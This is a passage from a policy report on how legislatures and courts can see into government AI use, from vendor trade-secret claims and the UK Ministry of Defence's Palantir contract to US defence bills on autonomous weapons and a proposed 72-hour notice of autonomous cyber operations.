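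Contracts can also apply rules made by someone other than their negotiators. Hegseth gave his officials 180 days to put one clause into every Pentagon AI contract. The White House budget office similarly used purchasing conditions to require political neutrality. Congress could set a limit by statute and order the Pentagon to write it into every agreement, together with the technical controls needed to enforce it. A public body would then set the limit, and the contracts would put it into effect.

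The public would still need to see the terms. OpenAI disclosed extracts from its agreement but did not say what kind of contract it was, although the remedies for a breach depend on that. Without the full text, outsiders cannot tell how the agreement locks in the law "as it exists today", or who decides whether the Pentagon has complied.

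## What does commercial confidentiality hide, and how can it be opened?

OpenAI decided which parts of its Pentagon agreement the public would read. Vendors of civilian software often withhold information too, usually by claiming that it is a trade secret. The claim can cover the model, its test results and the contract itself. Some of this secrecy protects real investment, but some of it hides a public body's own choices from the public, and occasionally from the public body itself.

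### How a trade-secret claim works

A company can claim a trade secret without any official examining the claim in advance, whereas an inventor who wants a patent has to satisfy an examiner and publish the invention. A 2016 EU directive protects information if people in the trade do not generally know it, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. US law applies much the same test.

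In a government purchase, the vendor first limits who can see the material and marks it confidential. The contract then requires the agency to protect it, and often to warn the vendor when an outsider asks for it. Suppose a journalist requests the test results. The agency forwards the request, the vendor objects, and the agency either refuses or sends a copy with the important lines blacked out. The journalist can appeal to an information regulator or a court, but must argue for the release of a document that only the other side has read. Until that appeal, nobody independent has checked the vendor's claim of confidentiality against the information itself.

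The agency has good reason to take the vendor's word, because the vendor may sue if it discloses too much, while the likely penalty for disclosing too little is an order to release the document later. The law also helps vendors more in some countries than in others. A British agency that refuses a request on commercial grounds must weigh the public interest in disclosure, but a US federal agency doesn't have to. In Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019), the US Supreme Court also dropped the requirement to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm.

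### Copying, gaming and ignorance

Vendors mostly fear copying, and that fear is justified for the model itself. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without having paid to train it, and a rival who reads a vendor's standing instructions can save months of trial and error. The case for secrecy is weaker for test results, because an error rate shows how good a product is without revealing how to build it. A vendor may lose sales by disclosing a poor error rate, but that is a reason for buyers to want it disclosed.

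The agency often chooses the threshold itself, as the college that McConvey and colleagues studied did, so the vendor may have no secret to protect. The case for keeping prices confidential is stronger, because a vendor that gives one customer a discount does not want the others to ask for it. But the terms on who may audit the system, who approves an update and what happens when the contract ends describe the state's own powers, and a competitor would gain little from reading them.

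Agencies worry more about gaming, which is why DWP withholds so much about its fraud model. Bank supervisors have raised the same worry about publishing their stress-test models. Disclosure helps a cheat only if it concerns something the cheat can change. Shopkeepers who traffic in food stamps can add a few cents to each sale if they learn that the model flags totals in whole dollars. But keeping that secret also prevents honest shopkeepers from explaining that their customers buy halal meat by the dollar. Nobody can use the error rate for claimants over 60 to commit fraud, and the threshold is of little use to claimants who never see their scores.

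Sometimes an agency can't disclose details of a system it uses because it doesn't have them. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Brauneis and Goodman of records requests to 42 US agencies, which found that the agencies lacked basic information, such as what data their systems had learned from. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined what vendors reveal when a buyer simply asks.

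The buyers were members of the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 US public bodies, mostly state and local governments. The coalition gives vendors a form called the AI FactSheet, with 23 open-ended questions about a system's purpose, data, testing and oversight. Two researchers scored 39 completed forms from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure). The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

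Vendors did best at describing what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 forms earning the top score. On training data, 22 forms received the lowest score and ten the middle one. One vendor wrote only that its data was "collected with proprietary methods". On testing, 21 forms reported no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a performance measure. Another vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which a buyer cannot interpret without knowing the questions. No vendor reported a repeatable test on a public dataset.

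The vendors' explanations support part of the case for secrecy. Vendors assumed that anything they wrote to a government could reach a competitor through a records request, and one called its methods "our edge". The coalition also publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, so vendors treated the forms as advertisements. One official said a vendor answered more openly because it knew the questions were not a "gotcha". That suggests some vendors would tell a buyer in private what they won't publish, though the evidence comes from a handful of interviews.

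Other vendors could not answer because they had built their products on another company's language model and did not know what data it was trained on. A rule that binds only the company that signs the contract would not reveal that information.

The sample is small and includes only vendors who wanted to sell to members of one coalition. But although these companies had a commercial reason to look open, more than half gave no test results. Kuehnert and colleagues advise governments to use the forms to start a conversation and to rely on audits, pilots and their own tests for evidence of quality.

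### The Palantir contract

A government contract should be easier to open to the public than an AI model, because the state is a party to it. The UK's *Procurement Act 2023* requires public bodies to publish most contracts worth more than £5 million. They normally have 90 days to do this, as the law firm Ward Hadaway explains, and may withhold commercially sensitive information if there is an overriding public interest in doing so.

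In December 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced that it would pay Palantir £240.6 million over three years, without holding a competition, for data software that supports decisions up to "live operational decision making". In *UK5* (2025), the formal notice of the planned award, the ministry argued that only Palantir could license the architecture on which the ministry's data analysis already ran. It said a new supplier would have to rebuild that architecture and have it cleared again for secret work, while the ministry would have to retrain staff and disrupt current operations.

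The ministry signed on 30 December. A second notice, the Ministry of Defence's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026), gives the price, the dates and a list of performance indicators. The indicators' headings cover the platform's availability, how quickly Palantir responds to faults, whether it meets particular programmes' deadlines, and social commitments such as creating jobs. None covers the accuracy of the software's output. The ministry added that it could supply a redacted copy of the contract on request after 90 days, "in line with the Procurement Act 2023".

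The Act contains no such arrangement, as Amin (2026) pointed out in *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract*, on the investigative site Democracy for Sale. More than six months after the deadline, the ministry had published neither the contract nor a reason for withholding it. An official told Amin that there was no particular reason for the omission, which was an "admin error". The ministry promised a redacted copy "imminently", but had not published it when the article came out on 12 November 2026.

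The explanation is plausible, since Transparency International found in October that three in ten contracts signed under the Act remained unpublished. But this contract had already drawn attention in Parliament. *Ministry of Defence* (2026), in Hansard, Parliament's official record, shows that on 10 February MPs from several parties had questioned the defence minister Luke Pollard about it and repeatedly asked why there had been no competition. Some suspected the influence of Peter Mandelson, the former ambassador to Washington, whose lobbying firm had Palantir as a client.

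Pollard replied that the ministry had followed the Act, that the Defence Secretary alone had made the decision and that Mandelson had no influence on it. The Ministry of Defence (2026) later added, in a written answer, that no ministers or former officials with prior links to Palantir had taken part. Pollard also told MPs that the data would stay in Britain under the ministry's control, and that Palantir could not change the system holding it without the ministry's consent. These protections are valuable if the contract contains them, but MPs had no text to check. When two of them asked about an exit strategy, Pollard said that the ministry took dependence on a single vendor seriously and kept its contracts under review, but he did not describe a strategy.

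Publication might not have settled that question. The ministry published its previous Palantir contract, a three-year agreement from 2022 worth £75 million, but left out the schedules, which included an "Exit Management Plan" according to the table of contents. David Allen Green, a former government procurement lawyer, argues in Empty City's *Land and Expand* that any such plan must have been inadequate, because by 2025 the ministry considered a change of supplier too disruptive to hold a competition. This is an inference, and Palantir may have been the best choice anyway. But under the legal test the ministry used, the more a department builds on one vendor's platform, the more easily it can show that switching would cause "disproportionate technical difficulties". If MPs had seen the exit plan in 2022, they could have asked about this dependence while there was still time to prepare a competition.

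Palantir was also advising the ministry on how to buy software. Amin and Geoghegan (2026), in *Revealed*, used freedom-of-information requests to obtain the records of the Defence Industrial Joint Council, where ministry officials meet the heads of about a dozen suppliers. The council does not publish its records. In September 2025 the ministry asked Palantir and five other members how it could buy software faster. In February 2026 Louis Mosley, head of Palantir's UK business, presented the results to Pollard and senior procurement officials in a 23-page report called "The Need for Speed".

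The report blamed "too much paperwork" and "too many unessential veto points". Its 35 recommendations included letting less senior officials approve deals and letting the ministry expand proven contracts without new competitions. The ministry's commercial director promised to pursue every recommendation. By May the ministry had rejected one outright and recorded "significant progress" on the others. According to the minutes, Mosley welcomed how the ministry had received the work.

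The December award came two months before the report, so the report did not cause it. Suppliers know where purchasing gets stuck, and Sue Hawley of the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption accepted that defence procurement needs to be faster, but she objected to the choice of adviser, which she compared to asking the fox to design the chicken house. The council has two trade union representatives but nobody from a university or a civil society group. A recommendation to expand contracts without competition would benefit a company that already holds a large one, and no independent expert was there to argue against it. Parliament could not argue against it either, because it did not know about the review. A duty to publish the council's minutes would have revealed most of the story so far, none of which depends on a secret algorithm.

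### Secrecy against the right to an explanation

A person harmed by a score needs less information than a parliament does, but it must be about one particular decision. Courts have responded in three different ways to vendors who refuse to disclose it.

In State v. Loomis (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let Northpointe keep secret how it calculates COMPAS risk scores. Eric Loomis argued that he could not contest his score without knowing the calculation. The court replied that he could check the answers and criminal record used to produce it, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It required future scores to carry a written warning that, among other things, Northpointe's secrecy prevents disclosure of how the tool weighs its factors. The warning gives judges a reason to trust the score less, but they have to guess how much less. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with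 the outcome, complained that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and had received few answers.

Houston's school district used software from the company SAS to estimate each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and relied on the estimates in deciding whom to dismiss. SAS kept its method secret from both the teachers and the district. The district also warned teachers that correcting one score would mean paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change their colleagues' scores. In Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District (2017), the federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith ruled that the teachers' claim of unfair procedure could go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were correct.

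Smith did not make SAS reveal anything. He wrote that if a public body bases serious decisions on a secret method that people cannot challenge, the remedy is to strike down the policy and leave the trade secret protected. The district settled a few months later and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could verify. Smith's reasoning seems better than the Wisconsin court's, since a person can supply accurate answers and still receive a wrong score. But other courts need not follow a trial court's preliminary ruling, and a public body that would rather keep its software may settle before a higher court can rule.

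The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) has given people a way to learn how confidential automated assessments of them were made. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of a poor automated credit rating from the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (case C-203/22, February 2025) held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied. According to the court's own summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision. Handing over a complex formula would not meet that standard, but showing how different personal data would have changed the result might.

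So the agency must explain its algorithm but need not disclose it, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*. A vendor can no longer withhold an explanation just by claiming secrecy. If the agency claims that even the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or the data-protection authority, which weighs the agency's interest against the customer's and decides what the customer may see.

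Austrian courts have since tested the strength and limits of this approach. In one case, reported in PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, the court rejected a trade secrets claim from a credit agency that did not specify the secrets or submit them for inspection, despite repeated requests. In June 2026, however, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court ruled that the general economic statistics a credit agency feeds into its algorithm are not, on their own, anyone's personal data. It set aside part of a judgment that had ordered an agency to hand over those statistics, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*.

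Data-protection law gives limited help to anyone trying to scrutinise a configuration. It gives customers rights over their own data and over decisions about them, but many important settings apply to everyone. The right to an explanation also depends on the decision being automated, so a public body can dispute that right by pointing to the official who formally decides.

### Five ways to open the record

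Legislators can choose among several remedies, and they differ mainly in who gets to see what.

| Remedy | What a legislator or citizen learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Publication with redactions | The price and the state's powers over audits, updates and exit | Whatever the parties black out, and usually how well the system works |
| Public register | That a system exists, what it is for and who runs it | Details that the agency exempts or the vendor leaves vague |
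| Confidential inspection by a court or auditor | The inspector's findings | The material behind them |
| Contractual audit rights | Nothing directly, because the results go to the agency | The results, unless the contract requires publication |
| Loss of secrecy as a condition of sale | Every item on a list fixed before the sale | Anything not on the list |

Publishing is easy, and it suits contracts better than models. The Palantir case shows that even where the law requires publication, a department can miss the deadline or publish the main text without the schedules that matter. A legislature could address both problems by naming the terms that no one may redact, starting with those on audit, updates and exit, and by stopping payments under a contract until the text is public. Stopping payments might be too drastic for software that troops are using, but a department could avoid this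 simply by publishing the text.

A register lets people ask about systems they would not otherwise have known about. But the GovAI forms show how little a register may contain when vendors write the entries and nobody checks them. Fixed questions would help, because "How many honest claimants did the system flag last year?" is much harder to answer with a slogan than an open question about performance.

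Confidential inspection can cover material that should not be published, including model weights and the signs a fraud model uses. It also addresses vendors' fear of being copied, which should make them more forthcoming. But the auditor has to be competent, and the public has to trust them. Reading the code may not reveal how a system treats particular people, so the auditor also needs to run the system on real cases. An auditor who reports to parliament can also examine the settings that apply to everybody, whereas a court usually considers only the dispute before it.

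Audit rights have to be in the contract from the start, because a vendor has little reason to grant them once the agency depends on its product. An agency with these rights may still prefer not to use them, or not to publish embarrassing results. Requiring it to send every audit to a legislative committee would reduce that temptation.

The most far-reaching option is to make openness a condition of sale. Idaho did this in 2019 for the tools its courts use to assess defendants before trial. Its law opens a tool's records to public inspection, auditing and testing, lets defendants see the calculations behind their own scores, and bars builders and users from invoking trade secrets to block disclosure in a criminal case. Under such a law, Loomis could have seen how COMPAS calculated his score.

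Some vendors would decline to sell on those terms, and a small state might be left with a worse product or none. A shorter list of disclosures would be easier for vendors to accept. It could cover the system's error rates for different groups on the agency's own cases, the threshold and who chose it, the population with which the system compares people, and the date of each version change. None of this would let a competitor rebuild the model, and little of it would help anyone game the system. If a vendor builds on another company's language model, the same condition would have to bind that company too. Otherwise, the vendor could truthfully answer that it does not know.

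## What can a parliament decide about military AI, and what can it see?

Idaho's legislature could open its courts' software to inspection because it writes the rules those courts follow. Most national parliaments have similar authority over their armed forces, but military AI is much harder to inspect. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute at New York University, finds that Congress has the power to regulate the US military but has done very little to regulate the military's use of AI. In 2026, during the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, members of Congress began to draft serious rules.

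### What a legislature can do

A statute can forbid a use of AI or set conditions on it. In the United States, members of Congress usually attach such rules to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, because it nearly always passes. The act for fiscal 2026 contained almost two dozen AI provisions, including a ban on certain foreign products such as DeepSeek, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) report in *The NDAA*.

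A legislature can also attach conditions to funding. The Senate Armed Services Committee's fiscal 2027 bill, for example, would bar the Pentagon from spending money to remove the Army's stockpiles from Europe. A legislature could similarly withhold money for a targeting system until an independent tester approves it. Such conditions are hard to evade because officials who spend money without authority break the law.

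Reporting duties are easier to pass because they leave the decision with the armed forces and only require them to describe it. An inquiry can examine the subject in more depth by questioning ministers, engineers and critics over several months, but its recommendations are not binding.

Some parliaments must also approve the use of force. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and German law requires the Bundestag, the lower house, to approve armed deployments abroad. But this power is poorly suited to governing AI. The Bundestag can only accept or reject the government's request, so it cannot add a condition about targeting software. A vote on whether to fight may also come months before someone changes the threshold at which a building appears on a target list.

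### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It requires designers to build these weapons so that the people using them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. Nobody has to control the weapon by hand, according to Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and colleagues cite. For example, a commander might study an area, conclude that the only vehicles there belong to the enemy, and release a weapon that chooses which of them to destroy. The commander has still exercised judgment about when, where and why to use the weapon.

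Senior officials decide what is appropriate in each case. Three of them must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts, and three must approve it again before forces use it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an "urgent military need".

Congress's last three defence acts require the Pentagon to report on these rules, which Congress did not write. The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. It must also report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The fiscal 2026 act requires it to notify the committees of any waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified document that gives the system's name, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration.

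All these duties concern decisions the Pentagon has already made. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, in a memorandum that also aims to speed up the adoption of AI. If the new version drops the phrase about human judgement, the committees may not hear of it for a month.

The fiscal 2026 act also required the Pentagon to develop a standard method for assessing its AI models, but let the department set the performance standards. The method isn't due until June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. This threshold would exclude a targeting tool used by 300 specialists but include a chatbot that drafts emails for 50,000 staff.

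Directive 3000.09 also leaves out much of the AI that now shapes military decisions. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it covers weapons with some autonomy, but not decision-support systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action. These systems have had little scrutiny because a human formally makes the decision.

The war in Iran involved a very large number of those decisions. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief AI officer. According to the declaration, xAI's model Grok contributed to work in the Maven Smart System that sent more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours, or about one target every three minutes. On the first day, US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets, ten times what they could process before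 Maven.

Those figures don't show whether human review was careful. If ten officers had divided the first day's list and worked round the clock, each target would have had about 14 minutes of one officer's time, compared with almost two and a half hours if there had been a hundred officers. To judge this, a committee therefore needs to ask how many people reviewed the targets and how often they rejected one, as well as whether a human approved every strike.

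### The defence bills of 2026

In May and June 2026, senators introduced half a dozen bills on military AI. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its defence bill on 10 June and based the AI rules mainly on a proposal by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text. The defence bill also includes large parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Kelly's bill was meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

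Kelly's own U.S. Senate bill, S. 4682, is the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. The House's plan is in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The three texts differ in how much they leave for the Pentagon to decide.

| | Senate committee | Kelly's S. 4682 | House committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Autonomous weapons and military AI | The same, but only weapons that can attack unsupervised need certification | Autonomous weapons, and software for planning, developing targets or recommending attacks |
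| Intervention and shutdown | Operators must be able to supervise, intervene, stop the system and take manual control | The same, where practicable and "appropriate given system design" | The Pentagon writes the requirements |
| Records | Data and logic behind target selection | The same, plus what the operators did | The Pentagon writes the requirements |
| Testing | Criteria in the statute, including realistic conditions and adversaries who adapt | Certification before deployment, and new tests after significant updates | In proportion to the risk |
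| Prohibited uses | Any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | None by name | None by name |
| Failures and near misses | Central repository | Central repository, modelled on aviation safety | Separate programme for reporting AI incidents |

Unlike Directive 3000.09, Kelly's bill defines its main term. "Ultimate human responsibility" means that a commander or operator can understand the setting in which the weapon operates, can supervise and stop its use of force, and can make sure it complies with the law. Just Security considers this the closest any of the bills comes to defining meaningful human control. But the requirements for supervision, shutdown and manual control apply only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer that builds a missile with no radio link could argue that an off switch isn't appropriate for that design. The qualification makes sense for a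 weapon that must work while the enemy jams its signals, but it also allows manufacturers' design choices to weaken a legal duty.

The requirement to keep records would help a legislature most. Suppose an aircraft bombs a clinic that a decision-support system had listed as a command post. With the records Kelly proposes, investigators could find out which data led to the listing, how the software produced it and what the operator did with the recommendation. Otherwise they would have to rely on people's memories of one decision among hundreds. Kelly's repository would also cover cases in which a human stopped an attack on a target the AI had wrongly chosen, so the Pentagon could discover a weakness before it led to deaths. The defence committees would receive a classified briefing on the trends twice a year, but would have to ask to see individual cases.

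Both the committee and Kelly rely on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent testing office. Under S. 4682, a weapon that can attack unsupervised would need the director's certificate to enter service, and the office would have to retest it after a significant software update. That would give a public official some control over updates, which vendors otherwise largely decide. But Liang reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress adds these duties without restoring the money, the office will either delay weapons that forces need or certify them after superficial tests.

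Kelly's bill would also do little about software that only recommends targets, requiring records and human oversight but no certificate. The House committee deals with such software directly, in a section that names operational planning, target development and recommendations to attack. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, called this a "big change". He said that in conventional planning, many specialists check one another's work, while an AI system may weigh the same factors but it is almost impossible to tell how it reached its answer.

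The House committee's version covers more systems but demands less of them. It would give the Pentagon a year to write the new policy and would not require it to suspend any programme in the meantime. The policy would have to include override mechanisms that are "realistic and combat-effective" and "appropriate" audit-trail requirements, but the secretary would decide what those words mean. The neighbouring section sets a goal of putting new AI models on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. In return, until the end of 2032, the defence committees would receive a twice-yearly report on which systems and uses the Pentagon had approved, restricted or suspended.

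One argument for leaving the details to the Pentagon is that a statute prescribing today's methods could keep a safer system out of service. Bill Bender, a retired general who was the Air Force's chief information officer, supports oversight by Congress but expects that restrictions will be hard to loosen quickly enough as the technology improves. The Senate committee mostly avoids this problem by requiring results, such as an operator's ability to stop the weapon, rather than particular techniques. The best joint bill would apply the Senate committee's requirements to all the systems that the House committee covers.

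Even that combination would leave out some decisions that a legislature is well placed to make, such as how much worse than a person the software may be. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would require proof that AI used in applying force makes no more errors than trained human operators. An early version of Maven would have failed that test. According to Just Security, it correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and only 30% of the time in snow. Members of Congress need no technical training to set such a standard, but they would have to specify which errors count, since those percentages don't show how often the software mistook a bus for a tank.

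A legislature could also set a minimum time for a person to decide on an attack. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), recommends a statutory minimum period before an autonomous system may carry out a lethal attack. A ship under missile attack could be hit during that wait, so the rule would need an exception like the one in Kelly's bill for supervised systems that intercept incoming threats. An extra ten minutes would usually make little difference to a planned strike on a building, and a minimum would stop commanders from shortening the review to meet a quota.

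The Senate committee's text categorically bans only one use of AI, deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. A proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would also have banned AI from nuclear targeting. The committee's protections against domestic surveillance, one of the two matters on which Anthropic refused to give way, are less specific than those in other Democratic bills. If the committee's text became law, most of the limits on such surveillance would still have to come from contracts and older statutes.

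Some critics doubt that any of these bills would bind the Pentagon. Responsible Statecraft quotes one who says that requiring "appropriate" human judgement without defining it is a loophole "likely to render the proposed legislation meaningless". This objection applies more to Directive 3000.09 than to the Senate committee's text, which adds functions that a tester can check. Another commentator, Michael Klare, thought the conditions for exceptions were strict but conceded that the department will always find a way around Congress if it is determined to.

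By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's bill was still the committee's version (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). That month the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was still urging Congress to include strong limits (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

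Negotiators then produced a joint text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December. Its titles on procurement and research include standards for autonomous defences against small drones, requirements for the autonomy of unmanned ships, and a section on the testing office's deputy directors and annual reports. These two titles contain no general rule on human judgement, but the negotiators may still have kept one elsewhere, because the House committee had put its version in a later title, on cyberspace. The joint text has no legal force until both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

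### Britain and Europe

Britain has relied more on inquiries. In 2023 the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, appointed a committee on AI in weapon systems, which published *Proceed with Caution* that December. The committee found that the government had no working definition of an autonomous weapon, so it proposed defining a fully autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets with lethal force without further action by an operator. It also urged the government to seek an international ban on AI in nuclear command and control, and to give Parliament enough time and information to examine policy before ministers make decisions. It warned ministers not to use secrecy to escape accountability.

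The government replied in February 2024 and declined to adopt a definition, arguing that one would soon be out of date and might hinder international talks. It also repeated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Parliament can hardly check that promise without a definition. That November the Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on how its staff must assess and approve AI. Like Directive 3000.09, it is a policy that the department can rewrite without a vote.

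The Lords committee had more time for the subject than any US committee marking up a defence bill, but ministers could reject its recommendations. The US Senate committee that drafted the AI rules also controls a bill the Pentagon needs. A British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons and can defeat any amendment it dislikes.

British MPs also have less information. The Commons Defence Committee has no statutory right to see classified papers. When MPs questioned the defence minister about the Palantir contract in February 2026, they had neither its text nor any record of how the software performs, so it was hard for them to ask informed questions about how the software ranks information or who chooses its settings.

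The European Parliament has no army to oversee, and the EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. In 2018 the Parliament called for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, but the call bound no government. It had more effect through the budget. The 2021 regulation on the European Defence Fund, which the Parliament adopted jointly with member states, pays for joint military research but bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons that leave no possibility of meaningful human control over strikes on people. A member state can still build such a weapon at its own expense. The restriction also does not cover software that recommends targets to a person, a gap it shares with the US directive.

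### Secrecy on top of opacity

All of these powers depend on knowing what the armed forces do. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House national security lawyer, describes two obstacles to that knowledge. The first black box is secrecy, because governments classify national security decisions and the public cannot see them. The second, inside the first, is an AI system whose reasoning its own users cannot follow. Even the few people with access to the classified decisions may therefore be unable to understand the system's part in them.

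Secrecy and opacity together are worse than either alone, because each weakens the usual remedy for the other. Researchers and journalists can test an opaque civilian algorithm from outside and publish what they find, but they cannot test a classified system. A committee with security clearance can call in the people who made a secret decision and ask for their reasons. But if an official can only answer that the software ranked the building highly, the committee cannot learn why the building was chosen.

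Sometimes the armed forces cannot see into the system either. According to the Brennan Center, the US Army warned in 2025 that a battlefield communications system designed by Palantir and Anduril, a weapons maker, was a "black box". The Army could not tell whether unauthorised users were reaching the system's applications and data. It has apparently reduced the problem since. But a committee cannot learn who can use a system by questioning the Army if the Army does not know.

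Human judgement is opaque too, and software can keep a more complete log than a planning staff. The Senate committee's requirement to record the logic of target selection is therefore useful even when nobody can fully explain the model. An investigator could rerun a case with one fact changed and see whether the recommendation changes. But someone with clearance must first know that there is a case to examine, and then ask for the log.

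Deeks has suggested that Congress regulate high-risk national security AI the way it regulates covert action, secret operations in which the United States hides its role. The president must personally approve a covert action and report it to the intelligence committees. Under the same procedure for AI, a senior official would have to take responsibility for a system, and a few legislators would learn that it exists.

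### A notice within 72 hours

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) develops a similar idea in detail. It proposes legislative notification, a legal duty on the executive to tell a parliamentary body about a decision within a fixed time. The duty would cover autonomous cyber operations, in which software breaks into or damages computer systems without a human approving each attack. The proposal is a design for a law that no country has tried.

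The duty would apply when a state authorises an offensive system of this kind that might affect civilian infrastructure such as a power grid. Purely defensive tools would be exempt. Within 72 hours, the government would have to notify a legislative committee with legal access to classified material. The notice would confirm that the state had recorded internally who deployed the system and who commanded the deployment, and that someone had assessed whether the expected harm was proportionate. It would also identify the scope of the targets and the foreseeable side effects, but leave out the underlying intelligence. The committee would later publish a redacted summary.

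A ministry could meet this duty with a form letter, so the committee would also be able to question, in closed session, the technical staff who did the internal review. Malik and colleagues reason that a false statement is easy to write but hard to defend under questioning. Members could ask a reviewer which records she had examined, what she had weighed against the military benefit and who had approved her conclusion. Vague or contradictory answers would show that the review had been a formality.

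Hegseth's six identical letters to Congress about Anthropic show why written notices need this support. A court found the letters inadequate, but it reviewed them only because Anthropic had sued. People affected by a secret cyber operation would seldom know whom to sue.

#### Which committees could receive it

Malik and colleagues compared six oversight bodies. Five have some legal access to classified material and can meet in private. But the laws that give them access often exclude particular operations, especially those still under way, and a notice sent within 72 hours of authorisation would concern such an operation.

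| Oversight body | Access to secret material | Obstacle to a 72-hour notice |
|---|---|---|
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Yes, with power to demand it | It may demand details of an operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is over |
| US House and Senate intelligence committees | Yes, with power to demand it | Their advance notice covers covert action, while most military operations go to other committees |
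| Australian joint committee on intelligence and security | Yes, with power to demand it | The law excludes all particular operations, whether past, current or proposed |
| French parliamentary delegation on intelligence | Yes, with limited power to demand it | The law excludes current operations and the government's instructions about them |
| German parliamentary control panel | The government must inform it, but may refuse | It oversees three intelligence services, not the armed forces' cyber units |
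| Indian standing committee on defence | Only what the government volunteers | It has no legal right to classified operational briefings |

They conclude that at most one of the six, the US intelligence committees, could lawfully receive such a notice today, and only for covert action. They explain the pattern as a bargain in which governments agreed to share secrets with legislators, who in return gave up second-guessing operations in progress. Australia's committee ranks near the top for general access but is the most completely shut out.

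The overall pattern is persuasive, but the count is too strict for Britain. The UK's Justice and Security Act 2013 also lets the committee consider an operational matter if the prime minister asks it to, or if an agency volunteers the information. A British government could therefore send a notice under current law, but the committee has no right to receive one, and a government with something to hide would be the least likely to send it.

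Malik and colleagues checked their reading of the statutes by having a language model code the same six bodies in three separate runs. All three runs gave the same result: only the US committees clearly qualified, and Germany was a partial case. But runs of the same model may all make the same mistakes, and the researchers say this check doesn't replace a second human coder.

Malik and colleagues base their proposed reform on Canada, which is not among the six. Its committee of parliamentarians on national security may review any activity unless it is still under way and the minister decides that a review would do harm. The minister must give reasons, and the exclusion ends when the operation does. Malik and colleagues would add a duty to hand over the authorisation record within 72 hours, even if the minister postpones the committee's review. This seems better than Australia's arrangement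 because it protects an operation while secrecy matters and still guarantees that someone outside the executive holds the evidence afterwards.

#### Two US systems of oversight

In the United States, the notice would have to work across two sets of laws and committees. Title 50 of the US Code governs intelligence work, including covert action, which the executive reports to the intelligence committees. Title 10 governs the armed forces, which report to the defence committees. Lawyers have argued for years about where covert action ends and traditional military activity begins. If the CIA and the military's Cyber Command used the same autonomous program against the same network, they would report it to different members of Congress under different rules.

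The division extends to how agencies evaluate AI. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes a section of the annual defence act that requires heads of intelligence agencies to track the safety, fairness and lawfulness of the AI they buy or build. The Pentagon's assessment framework is separate and has its own timetable. A vendor that sells one model to both the Pentagon and an intelligence agency could face two sets of tests, and the legislators who oversee one buyer would not automatically see the other's results.

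Malik and colleagues argue that the gap in oversight is larger on the military side. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 48 hours of a sensitive operation to kill or capture a particular person, but it briefs them on cyber operations only once a quarter. They propose amending the law to require a notice for each deployment.

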